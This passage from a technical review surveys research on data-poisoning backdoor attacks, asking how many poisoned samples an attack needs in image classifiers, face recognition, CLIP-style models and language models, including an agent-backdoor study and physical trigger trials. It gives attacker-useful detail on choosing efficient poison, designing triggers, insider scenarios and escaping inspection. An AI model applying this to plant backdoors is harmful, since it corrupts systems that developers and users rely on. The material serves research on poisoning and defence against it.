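Other attacks need far more than 75 images. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined ready-made backdoored vision transformers, a newer type of model that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. With 1% of the training images poisoned, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, the attacks on some models succeeded only about 40% to 70% of the time. The paper leaves out lower rates because attacks at those rates generally fail. The transformer design may not be the reason for these results, since several of the attacks use subtle triggers, such as a slight warping of the picture.

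The poisoning rate is no more reliable as a guide for face recognition. Le Roux and colleagues failed to plant a backdoor in a face extractor with a poisoning rate of 0.0001, almost exactly the rate at which the sunglasses backdoor succeeded on Chen and colleagues' classifier.

### The same rate in data sets of different sizes

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested whether the poisoning rate is enough to predict success. They held the rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisoned images grew from 5 to 500. They tried two backdoor attacks that hide the poison from a human inspector. They tested Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on a network trained from scratch. For the hidden-trigger attack, they retrained only the last layer of an existing network. This attack leaves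 the trigger out of the training images and makes the poisoned images resemble triggered ones in the network's internal features. Each trial used a different random choice of images and classes, and the success rate is the share of trials in which the attack worked.

| Training images | Poison count | Clean-label attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 9.8% | 50% |
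| 10,000 | 100 | 3.9% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4.0% | 56% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% |

At the same 1% poisoning rate, the clean-label attack almost always failed or almost always worked, depending on the size of the data set. If the smaller sets kept the ten classes equal, the target-class share also stayed near 10%, so it can't explain the rise in success either. The number of poisoned images did change, and with it the number of times the network trained on them.

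But the size of the data set also affects how well the network learns in general. A network trained from scratch on 500 pictures barely learns to recognise anything, which may be why it doesn't learn the trigger either. The hidden-trigger results fit this explanation. In those experiments, the network could already process images before the poison was added, and the attack's success rate levelled off at about 100 poisoned images. Beyond that, five times as much poison among five times as much clean data made no clear difference, with standard errors of around five points. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that researchers can't compare attacks by the percentage of images poisoned unless the data sets are the same size.

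### The same count among more clean images

The complementary experiment would keep the poisoned images the same and add clean ones. No one appears to have published this experiment for an ordinary supervised image classifier. This is a serious gap because a company that collects more photographs would want to know whether they weaken the attack.

The closest evidence comes from models trained on images with captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP-style models, which have one network for images and another for text. Contrastive training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. The poisoned images were varied pictures with a small checkerboard patch,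 paired with captions that mention the target class.

When 300 of 3 million image-caption pairs (0.01%) were poisoned, the model assigned a triggered picture to the chosen one of 1,000 classes about 50% of the time. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each poisoning rate, which took about 10,000 GPU hours for three rates. To reduce the computing needed for further experiments, they instead measured how much more similar the embeddings of two triggered pictures were than those of two ordinary ones, in standard deviations. With 300 poisoned pairs, the average similarity rose from about 0.1 to 0.78, or roughly five standard deviations.

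Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the data set. By this measure, 300 poisoned pairs worked equally well among 50,000 pairs and among 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack remained effective in data sets of up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that after enough exposures to the poisoned pairs, more clean data doesn't dilute their effect. If every model trained for the standard 30 passes, 300 poisoned pairs meant 9,000 exposures at every data set size. With the smallest data set, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained about six poisoned pairs. With the largest, about one batch in ten contained a poisoned pair.

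The number of poisoned images predicts success much better here than their share of the training data does, as long as the number is high enough. A small number lost its effect as the clean data grew, so the number needed was not strictly constant. The similarity measure also differs from the attack success rate. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work when the model compared pictures with phrases but fail when they trained a separate classifier on the model's embeddings.

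Network size and trigger position also affected whether the same models learned the backdoor. An image network with 1 million parameters never learned it, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. With 75 poisoned pairs, the models learned the backdoor if the patch was always in the same corner, but hardly at all if it moved around. Above about 300 pairs, the moving patch produced a stronger backdoor than the fixed one, and it worked wherever the patch appeared. Triggers that vary, as any object worn in front of a camera will, take more poisoned images to learn.

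### What language models add

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the missing experiment on language models, at a much larger scale, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while 100 did not. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. To vary the amount of data without changing the model, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and again found little difference.

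Souly and colleagues also varied how the poison was spread over the training batches. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model had to train on more of them before it learned the backdoor. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so ten poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than ten in separate batches. This makes almost no difference in an image classifier with very little poison, because nearly every poisoned image lands in a batch of its own. With Turner and colleagues' 75 images, about 7% of the batches would have held any poison, and very few would have held two poisoned images.

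In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately while fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters to act as an agent. They counted a backdoor as installed if it activated on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. In 161 runs, no backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

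The threshold in *SilentCall* is three to four times the 250 that Souly and colleagues found, so the number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the model has to learn, even if it barely depends on the amount of clean data. *SilentCall* also provides weaker evidence that the amount of clean data matters little, because its clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181. However, when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most models with a backdoor also misfired on requests without the trigger.

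The finding that language models need a fixed number of poisoned samples may not carry over to image classifiers. The language models in the pretraining experiments trained on each poisoned document about once, while an image classifier typically trains on each image a hundred times or more. The number of poisoned images therefore doesn't determine how many times the classifier trains on them. If developers double their clean photographs, each poisoned image comes up as often as before if they still make 100 passes, but half as often if they keep the total number of training steps the same.

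Image classifiers also differ from language models because their training data has class labels. In a face classifier, extra clean photographs of the manager lower the poisoned share of the target class, but extra photographs of strangers don't. The text experiments have no equivalent of this distinction. A trigger phrase also has exactly the same characters each time, while a photographed object changes with angle, distance and light. The language-model results make it plausible that the number of poisoned images needed stays nearly constant as the clean dataset grows, but this would still have to be tested by adding clean images to the target class and to the other classes separately.

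### Poison that does more with fewer images

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned images are far from equally useful to an attack, although all the counts so far treat them as interchangeable. They counted forgetting events, in which a network gives a poisoned image the target label at one training step and a different label at the next. On CIFAR-10, 66.1% of the poisoned images were never forgotten after the network had learned them, 17.0% were forgotten once and 16.9% more than once. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found nearly the same split, with about 62% never forgotten.

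The attack depends mostly on the poisoned images that the network repeatedly forgets during training. When Xia and colleagues removed the never-forgotten images first, they could discard 40% of the poisoned images with almost no drop in the attack's success. Success fell quickly only after they had removed about 60% and started removing the forgettable images. Removing images at random reduced success from the start. Adding more poisoned images at random mostly added redundant ones, since the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same.

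Xia and colleagues favoured forgettable images and needed only 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random selection to match its success. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. When the victim used a different network or training settings, the savings ranged from 9% to 59%. To find the best images, they had to train networks repeatedly on the full training set, which an insider who can only slip in a few photographs may not be able to do.

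Selection helps more in clean-label attacks. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who supplies the pictures for one class and knows nothing about the others, like an employee who sends in their own photographs for a face recognition system. They poisoned the pictures that least resembled the rest of the class, judging by the features of a network trained on other data. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 250 images, which is 5% of the target class and 0.5% of the training set. With a patch as the trigger, selecting the images raised the attack's success rate from 30.8% to 90.0%, compared with 78.3% for 1,000 random images. With a blended picture as the trigger, selection raised the rate less, from 28.9% to 47.7%.

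Both methods exploit the fact that a network can label a typical member of a class from the image's content, without the trigger, whereas the trigger is the easiest cue in an atypical image. The methods don't work as well on every data set. On German traffic signs, poisoning 5% of the target class with the same patch gave a success rate of 5.7% with random images and at most 10.4% with selected ones. Even poisoning 20% of the class raised the rate to only 21.3%.

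The attacker can also improve the trigger. Most triggers, like the patch on a digit or the sunglasses on a face, are unrelated to the target class, so the network must learn the connection from the poisoned images alone. *Narcissus* (2022) computes a pattern that a network already partly associates with the target class, and training strengthens that association. Unlike sunglasses, such a pattern can't be bought in a shop. The attack is clean-label and needs only examples of the target class. The paper reports that it works with 0.05% of the training data or less, which is at most 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10. It also reports a success rate 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks, partly because those attacks have very little effect with so few poisoned images.

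Hayase and Oh kept the trigger fixed and optimized the poisoned images to make the backdoor stronger. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates how a network's answers change during training. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one image would shift the network's answer on another. This let them estimate the result of training on each version of the poisoned images by solving an equation instead of training a network. They then tested the images on real networks.

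| Poison count | Computed images | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Thirty computed images did slightly better than 300 random ones. Hayase and Oh explain this by working out what a single poisoned image *x*<sub>p</sub> with the false label *y*<sub>p</sub> does to the answer on a triggered test image *x*<sub>a</sub>:

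change in f(x<sub>a</sub>) = [k(x<sub>p</sub>, x<sub>a</sub>) / k(x<sub>p</sub>, x<sub>p</sub>)] · (y<sub>p</sub> − f(x<sub>p</sub>))

Here *f* is the model trained on clean data, and *k* is the kernel's similarity between two images after subtracting the part already explained by the clean data. The last factor is large when the clean model's prediction is far from the false label. The denominator is small when the poisoned image is very close to clean ones. The most effective poison is therefore an image that is nearly identical to a clean one but has the opposite label, so that only the small remaining difference, the trigger, accounts for the change of label. The computed images fit this description. Their trigger was fainter than the one used in the attack, and it became fainter as the number of images decreased.

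These are the lowest counts for any backdoor in this group of experiments, and they depend on favourable conditions. The task had only two classes, the network left out a standard component that the kernel software couldn't handle, and the attacker first trained a network on the clean data. In a separate test with ten computed images, success fell from 96.3% to 73.4% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the data. The attack is still strong at that rate, but an insider with no access to the rest of the data would have less information for designing it.

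### What pushes the number up

Attackers need more poisoned images if they keep the labels correct. Turner and colleagues tried the plain patch attack on CIFAR-10 using only correctly labeled images from the target class. It was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images, and even with 1,250, a quarter of the class, it passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The dirty-label version had needed about 75 images. Nguyen and colleagues got better results from the plain clean-label attack, reaching 78.3% success with 1,000 randomly chosen images, but they attacked a single class and used a different network.

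To reduce the number of poisoned images needed, Turner and colleagues altered the images slightly so that a network would find them hard to classify but a person would still accept their labels. With 75 of these images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half the classes. During training, the network's loss on the altered images was low with the trigger but stayed high without it, which supports their explanation that the network relied on the trigger to classify them correctly.

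An attacker might accept having to poison more images in order to keep their labels correct, because wrong labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabeled poisoned images among 50,000 and used a simple classifier trained on 1,024 clean images to rank the whole set by how suspicious each image was. A person checking the 300 most suspicious images would have found about 20 of the 100. Finding one would be enough to start an investigation, so an attack that needs only a few dozen images can still fail if somebody checks the most suspicious ones.

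Faint triggers also raise the number of poisoned images needed. When Turner and colleagues reduced the contrast of the patch, their attack stopped working with 75 images but still worked with 300. Hayase and Oh's best images had the faintest triggers, but they computed each image to make a faint trigger effective, while Turner and colleagues only reduced the contrast. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attacker could make up for some of the weakness by showing a stronger trigger after training. Wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing the full-contrast patch instead succeeded almost always.

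Developers often raise the number of poisoned images an attack needs without meaning to. Most of them use data augmentation, randomly flipping, shifting or cropping the training images so that the network learns to handle variation. Augmentation made Turner and colleagues' patch in one corner almost useless, because the flips and crops moved it or cut it off. When they redesigned the trigger to survive these changes, augmentation made the attack stronger. They suspect that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder and so makes the network rely more on the trigger. Glasses would probably behave like the redesigned trigger, since they move with the face and look much the same when flipped, but these experiments didn't include them.

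Schwarzschild and colleagues found that training and attack settings can greatly affect success rates. With 500 poisoned images and settings close to those of the original paper, the clean-label attack worked in 86% of trials. When they added augmentation and normalisation, a routine rescaling of pixel values, it worked in 1%. When they kept the original training settings but halved the permitted change to each pixel, it worked in 10%. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate was 69%, but it fell to 18% when they replaced an outdated network with a common modern one, and to 20% when they instead shrank the patch from eight pixels across to three.

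They then set up a benchmark with routine training practices, three widely used networks and the smaller pixel changes. With 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack succeeded 1% of the time on average and the hidden-trigger attack 2.7%. The clean-label attack had succeeded 92% of the time in the last row of their earlier table, with the same number of poisoned images and the same data set size. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, neither attack succeeded in any of 25 trials with 250 poisoned images.

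Schwarzschild and colleagues also asked how many images one outsider could supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class.

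## What theory says about why a few samples suffice

In the handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues poisoned, the bottom right corner is dark in every clean image. A linear classifier can tell two digits apart by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight, adding up the results and checking the sign. A pixel in that corner is always 0 in the clean images, so its weight has no effect on their scores. If a handful of poisoned images have the pixel lit and carry the wrong digit's label, they alone determine the weight. Training can make it large enough for the classifier to give those images the wrong label without changing its answer on any clean image, and adding a million more clean images with dark corners would not change this.

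Glasses are a less clear-cut trigger, because some people in the clean data wear them too. The theories differ mainly in how they treat triggers that partly resemble features of clean images.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized the intuition for two-class problems in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. The learner chooses from a set H of classifiers, one of which labels all clean data correctly. The attacker draws *m* random examples of one class, adds a trigger and gives them the other class's label, the target label. The learner then picks any classifier in H that matches every label in the combined clean and poisoned data. The attack succeeds if this classifier gives the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered examples.

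Whether this is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call the memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate regions of the input space that the learner can label in any way at all while still agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data. "Digits with a lit corner pixel" is one such region for the linear classifier above. They proved that a backdoor requires a capacity of at least 1, counting only regions that a permitted trigger can move images into. They also proved that a capacity of 1 is enough for an attack to exist, provided that the number of poisoned samples is at least about

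m ≈ (1/ε) · (VC(H) + log(1/δ))

up to a constant factor. Here δ is the chance that the attack fails, and VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. If a classifier from a limited set fits *m* random triggered examples perfectly, it is unlikely to be wrong on many other triggered examples, and clean examples only narrow the learner's choice of classifier. The poisoning rate can therefore fall towards zero while the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

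The formula doesn't explain why the count can be as low as 57. A colour image of 47 by 55 pixels, DeepID's input size, contains 7,755 numbers, and a linear classifier on that many inputs has a VC dimension of about 7,755. For a 90% success rate, the formula gives nearly 80,000 poisoned samples, ignoring its constant factor, and more for a deep network. This estimate is so high because the guarantee has to cover even the most contrived classifier that fits the data, while real training tends to find simple rules. The assumption of zero training error is closer to practice, since Chen and colleagues' network fitted nearly all its training images.

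Manoj and Blum also worked out the capacity in particular cases. If the inputs have *d* dimensions but the clean data occupy a subspace of only *s* dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least *d* − *s*. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random one works if *d* is large enough compared with *s*. If the clean data fill a solid region in all *d* dimensions, a linear classifier has no spare capacity, so no backdoor is possible under their definition. A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even then, because it can make exceptions at isolated points that clean data almost never hit.

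Manoj and Blum considered a learner with less of this freedom. It accepts only linear classifiers with a wide margin, meaning that every example lies well away from the boundary between the classes. If the trigger moves examples by no more than that margin and there are enough poisoned samples, no acceptable classifier fits all the data, so failing to find one is a sign of poisoning.

Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set can fail to produce a backdoor when a model trains on it alone, but produce a reliable one when the model also trains on clean examples of the same task and format. They saw this in language models and in an image classifier. Their explanation, which they illustrate with a toy model, is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, because the model could link the target behaviour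 to the trigger or to anything else the examples have in common. Clean examples rule out the alternatives to the trigger.

### Triggers that clean data rarely resemble

Manoj and Blum's theory says whether a backdoor is possible but not which trigger works best. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied a trigger that adds the same fixed shift to every poisoned input. For a poisoning rate ρ, they proved that

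error on triggered inputs ≤ (1/ρ) · (learning error) + K · (overlap/ρ)<sup>a</sup>

where K and *a* are positive constants that depend on how they measure error. The learning error is the model's ordinary error on data like its training set. The overlap is the probability that a clean input lies far from its class average in the direction of the trigger, where "far" means at least a quarter of the trigger's length. If clean inputs often lie that far out, the model can't easily separate them from triggered ones.

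An attacker can reduce the overlap by making the trigger stronger or by choosing a direction in which clean data vary little. For data that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, Wang and colleagues proved that the direction of smallest variance is the best choice. Even in this direction, the square of the trigger's strength has to grow in proportion to ln *n*, where *n* is the size of the training set. It has to grow because they call an attack successful only if its error shrinks as fast as a clean model's, so the overlap must keep shrinking as the training set grows. Going from a thousand images to a million doubles ln *n*, which raises the required strength by a factor of only 1.4. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any strength works in that direction.

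Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. Raising the pixel value of a corner patch from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 99%. Three newer attacks with subtle triggers also shifted the data further along low-variance directions, relative to the normal variation there, than the *BadNets* patch did.

Chen and colleagues' faint black frames may have needed more samples than the purple sunglasses because the frames look more like what clean photographs already contain, which would also fit the theory. But nobody has measured how much clean faces vary in the directions of these two triggers.

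Wang and colleagues held the poisoning rate ρ fixed as the data set grew, so their result doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough. With *m* poisoned samples out of *n*, 1/ρ equals *n*/*m*. The learning error usually shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*, so if *m* stays fixed, the first term of the bound grows with the data set until the bound guarantees nothing. They left open whether an attack can succeed as the rate approaches zero.

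### A single poisoned sample

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for a single poisoned sample in the entire training set. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data.

Their linear classifier gives an input *x* the score f·x, the sum of its values multiplied by the weights *f*, and chooses the class by the sign. Training minimises

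½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·(f·x))

where *y* is the label, +1 or −1. The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every sample whose score doesn't reach 1 on the correct side, and C sets how much this matters.

The attacker picks a random direction and submits one sample, *x*<sub>p</sub>, which is that direction stretched to length *r*, with the label +1. For an image, length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The sample isn't a photograph with a trigger added. It is the trigger alone, and it would look like random noise. Later, the attacker adds B·x<sub>p</sub> to any input, where B is the largest score, positive or negative, that the classifier can give a clean input. The theorem guarantees that every clean input then gets the target label, with high probability, if

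r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here *n* is the number of clean training samples, R is an upper limit on their length, and τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between any of these samples and the random direction.

The proof is by contradiction. If training ended with the poisoned sample scoring below 1, the penalty on that sample would still push its score up with strength C·r². The term that keeps the weights small would push the score down with a strength below 1, and the clean samples together would push it down with at most C·nτR·r. If *r* meets the condition, the upward push is stronger than the other two combined, so the weights can't be at the minimum and training can't have ended. The finished classifier must therefore score the poisoned sample at 1 or more. Adding B·x<sub>p</sub> to a clean input then raises its score by at least B, enough to move even the lowest clean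 score to the target side.

The attacker needs to know the type of model, the training algorithm and the values of *n*, R, B and C, but not any individual training sample. An insider might know or estimate this information.

The guarantee's weakness is that it requires a very long poisoned sample. When *n* is large, the condition is roughly r > nτR, so the required length grows with the number of training samples. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, τ must be about 0.09 for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. The poisoned sample must then be about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean image. For 1,000 MNIST digits, the factor is about 145. No image file could hold such a sample, because pixel values have a maximum. A random direction also has negative values, which a pixel can't have unless the developers rescale the data.

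The condition is much easier to meet if the attacker knows a direction that clean data don't use, because it becomes r > 1/√C and no longer depends on *n*. With C = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, two fully lit pixels in the dark corner of an MNIST digit have a length of 1.41, which is above the threshold of 1. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the poisoned linear classifier then gives clean inputs exactly the same scores as an unpoisoned one. The trigger still has to be B times stronger when the attacker uses it, but it can stay within the pixel range if the attacker spreads a fainter pattern over more than B² unused pixels.

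They extended the result to ReLU networks, in which each hidden layer replaces negative outputs with zero. The required length again depends on *n*. The theorem assumes squared-error loss, very wide layers, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. It also assumes that the network has no bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their outputs. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so an attacker can strengthen the trigger until it outweighs the rest of the image. The attacker also needs to know how quickly the output changes around the poisoned sample.

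In experiments, poisoned samples worked even when they were much shorter than the theorems require. Peinemann and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images, and vehicles from animals on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both tasks, one poisoned sample was enough to give every triggered test image the target label. The poisoned CIFAR-10 sample was at most as long as the longest clean image, but the researchers don't list MNIST among the data sets for which this was true.

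However, the CIFAR-10 trigger that Peinemann and colleagues added to test images was about four times as long as the longest clean image. This pushes pixel values far outside their normal range, so no camera could produce such a picture. The experiment shows that a network can learn a backdoor from one sample in 50,000, but not that a person could trigger it by wearing something. When Hayase and Oh poisoned a single image with a faint striped pattern, even their computed version reached only 11.0% success. Peinemann and colleagues also did not study detectability, and a developer who checks for images of pure noise might well find the poisoned sample.

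### How much stronger a rarer trigger has to be

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how an attacker can trade poisoned samples for trigger strength. In its model, the clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts these samples by a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. The paper's "budget curve" gives the smallest α that reaches a chosen success rate for each π.

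The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)·(u·x)² + c

Seddik and Seddik compare two kinds of training using a model with two parts. The first part is an ordinary linear classifier, and the second measures the input along a direction *u* and squares the result. In lazy training, the network's internal features barely change, and training only changes how the network combines them. They represent this by setting β to zero, because a fixed random direction in a space with many dimensions hardly overlaps with the trigger. In feature learning, the features adapt to the data, so they point *u* at the trigger, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. When they let training choose *u* as well, the learned direction had between 64% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger.

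Without feature learning, the poisoned samples shift the weights *w* along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the fraction of poisoned samples and α is the trigger strength. Adding the trigger moves an input by α in the same direction, so its score for the target label changes by an amount proportional to πα². To keep the same success rate with a smaller π, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π<sup>−1/2</sup>.

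With feature learning, the poison also gives the squared term a coefficient β proportional to πα². On a triggered input, the square contributes another factor of α², so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. The required trigger strength then grows only as π<sup>−1/4</sup>. An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned samples needs a trigger 10 times stronger against a lazy learner, but only about 3.2 times stronger against a feature learner.

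The next table applies their formulas for small π to a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and an attack that succeeds 90% of the time. The strengths are in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger.

| Poisoned fraction of the source class | Strength needed, lazy | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

These figures are large, but a faint pattern can amount to many standard deviations in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers in high-variance directions need a smaller α, but their formula implies the opposite. The required α is proportional to 1/T, with T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where *v* is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of the clean data. T is large where the variance is small, so triggers in low-variance directions need a smaller α, which agrees with Wang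 and colleagues.

In both kinds of training, the poison hardly affects clean accuracy as long as π is small. The attack success rate also has the same upper limit in both, slightly below 100%, however strong the trigger is.

The fraction π is a share of the class that the attacker takes samples from. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses a very similar two-class model but measures poison as a share of the whole training set. If the two classes are the same size, 1% by that measure is 2% by Seddik and Seddik's.

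In most of their tests on image data, they fitted Gaussian clouds to pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, then trained the neuron on 10,000 points drawn from these clouds, not on the images. The budget curves had slopes close to −1/4 and −1/2, as predicted. On the cloud fitted to CIFAR-10 ships and birds, with π at 1% and α at 3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 28% without it. They also trained a neural network in both ways and found that feature learning needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned fraction. The poisoned fractions for the neuron ranged from 1% to 36%, so applying the curve to the 0.01% rates of the face experiments is an extrapolation.

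Chen and colleagues' experiments offer a rough check of the theory, because training only the last layer of VGG-Face amounts to fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. When the trigger was the faint sunglasses, backdooring this model took many more poisoned samples than backdooring DeepID, which was trained from scratch, as the theory would suggest. When the trigger was random noise, it took very few. That fits the theory only if the noise moved the fixed features a long way in a rarely used direction, which the experiment didn't measure.

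### Whether the theories predict a constant count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found in language models, but it explains them only partly. If the poison count stays fixed while the clean data grow, the poisoning rate π falls and the trigger still has to get stronger, although slowly. Sixteen times as much clean data requires a trigger twice as strong with feature learning and four times as strong without it. If the trigger's strength is fixed instead, both laws require a constant poisoning rate, so the poison count has to grow in proportion to the clean data.

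An experiment could still find that the same number of poisoned samples works as the data set grows if its trigger was stronger than necessary to begin with. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned image-caption pairs and increased the data set 60-fold without weakening the backdoor. Under the −1/4 law, the minimum trigger strength would have risen by a factor of about 2.8, but their checkerboard patch may already have been strong enough to meet the new minimum. Their attack with 75 pairs, which weakened in the largest data sets, would then have started closer to the minimum. This comparison is rough because they trained a different kind of model and didn't vary the strength of the patch.

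The theories agree much better about triggers in unused directions than about triggers that overlap with clean data:

| Theory | Trigger in a direction that clean data don't use | Trigger in a direction that clean data use |
|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | A fixed count is enough | Depends on the classifier; impossible for a linear one if clean data fill a solid region |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed rate | Any strength works | Strength grows as √(ln *n*) |
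| Peinemann and colleagues, one sample | Fixed length is enough | Guaranteed if length grows roughly in proportion to *n* |
| Seddik and Seddik, fixed count | Required strength approaches zero as the variance does | Strength grows as *n*<sup>1/2</sup> (lazy) or *n*<sup>1/4</sup> (feature learning) |

The growth rates in the last column are consistent with each other. Peinemann and colleagues give a length that is always enough, even if all the clean samples push against the poisoned one, so a shorter sample may also work. Seddik and Seddik calculate the strength an attacker actually needs against one simple classifier. That classifier has too few parameters to memorise individual samples, so its fit is a compromise between the poisoned samples and the clean ones. Manoj and Blum's learner fits every training sample. Large image classifiers that train for hundreds of passes are closer to Manoj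 and Blum's learner, which favours a constant number of poisoned samples, at least for a trigger that few clean images resemble.

### What separates these models from face recognition

All four theories of how much poison an attack needs deal with classification into two classes, while Chen and colleagues' network had to distinguish 1,283 people. With two classes of equal size and little poison, the poisoned share of the target class is about twice the poisoning rate. The theories therefore don't establish which of these figures matters, although the two can differ greatly for a face classifier.

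Seddik and Seddik's neuron minimises squared error on noisy data, so the clean samples never stop influencing the weights. Classifiers, by contrast, normally use cross-entropy loss, under which an image that the network already labels confidently has almost no influence on the next update. The few poisoned images that the network still gets wrong would then gain influence as training goes on, which could make real networks easier to poison than the budget curve suggests. The theories also mostly describe the end of training, so they don't predict how many times a network has to process each poisoned image.

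Most of these results assume a trigger that adds the same numbers to every input. Glasses instead cover part of the face, and their appearance changes with the angle of the head and the light. They therefore shift the poisoned images in many directions instead of one, and none of the formulas gives the number of samples needed to cover that variation. The models fit systems that compare embeddings even less well, since the person whom an impostor wants to match may have no label in the training data.

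## Trials with real objects on real people

Physical trials test whether a backdoor still works when nobody can edit the test image and when pose, distance, light and the camera change how the trigger looks. Chen and colleagues' test on five friends had mixed results, and later groups have photographed more people and objects.

### Seven objects on ten people

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, two temporary face tattoos, white tape and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 pictures with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore none of the objects in 535 pictures and one in the other 2,670.

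Wenger and colleagues started with three networks already trained on celebrity faces (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet), gave each a new last layer for the ten volunteers, and retrained the last two layers. They trained on 80% of the clean photographs plus randomly chosen photographs of people with one of the objects, and labelled this second group as the target person. They tested the attack on the remaining photographs with that object, using each volunteer as the target in turn and averaging the results.

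The table gives the attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 25%, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
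| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

On VGG16, every object except the earrings reached at least 98%. The paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for the sunglasses. But the stickers lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points on two of the three networks, from the 99% to 100% that unpoisoned networks achieved, and a developer might well notice that drop.

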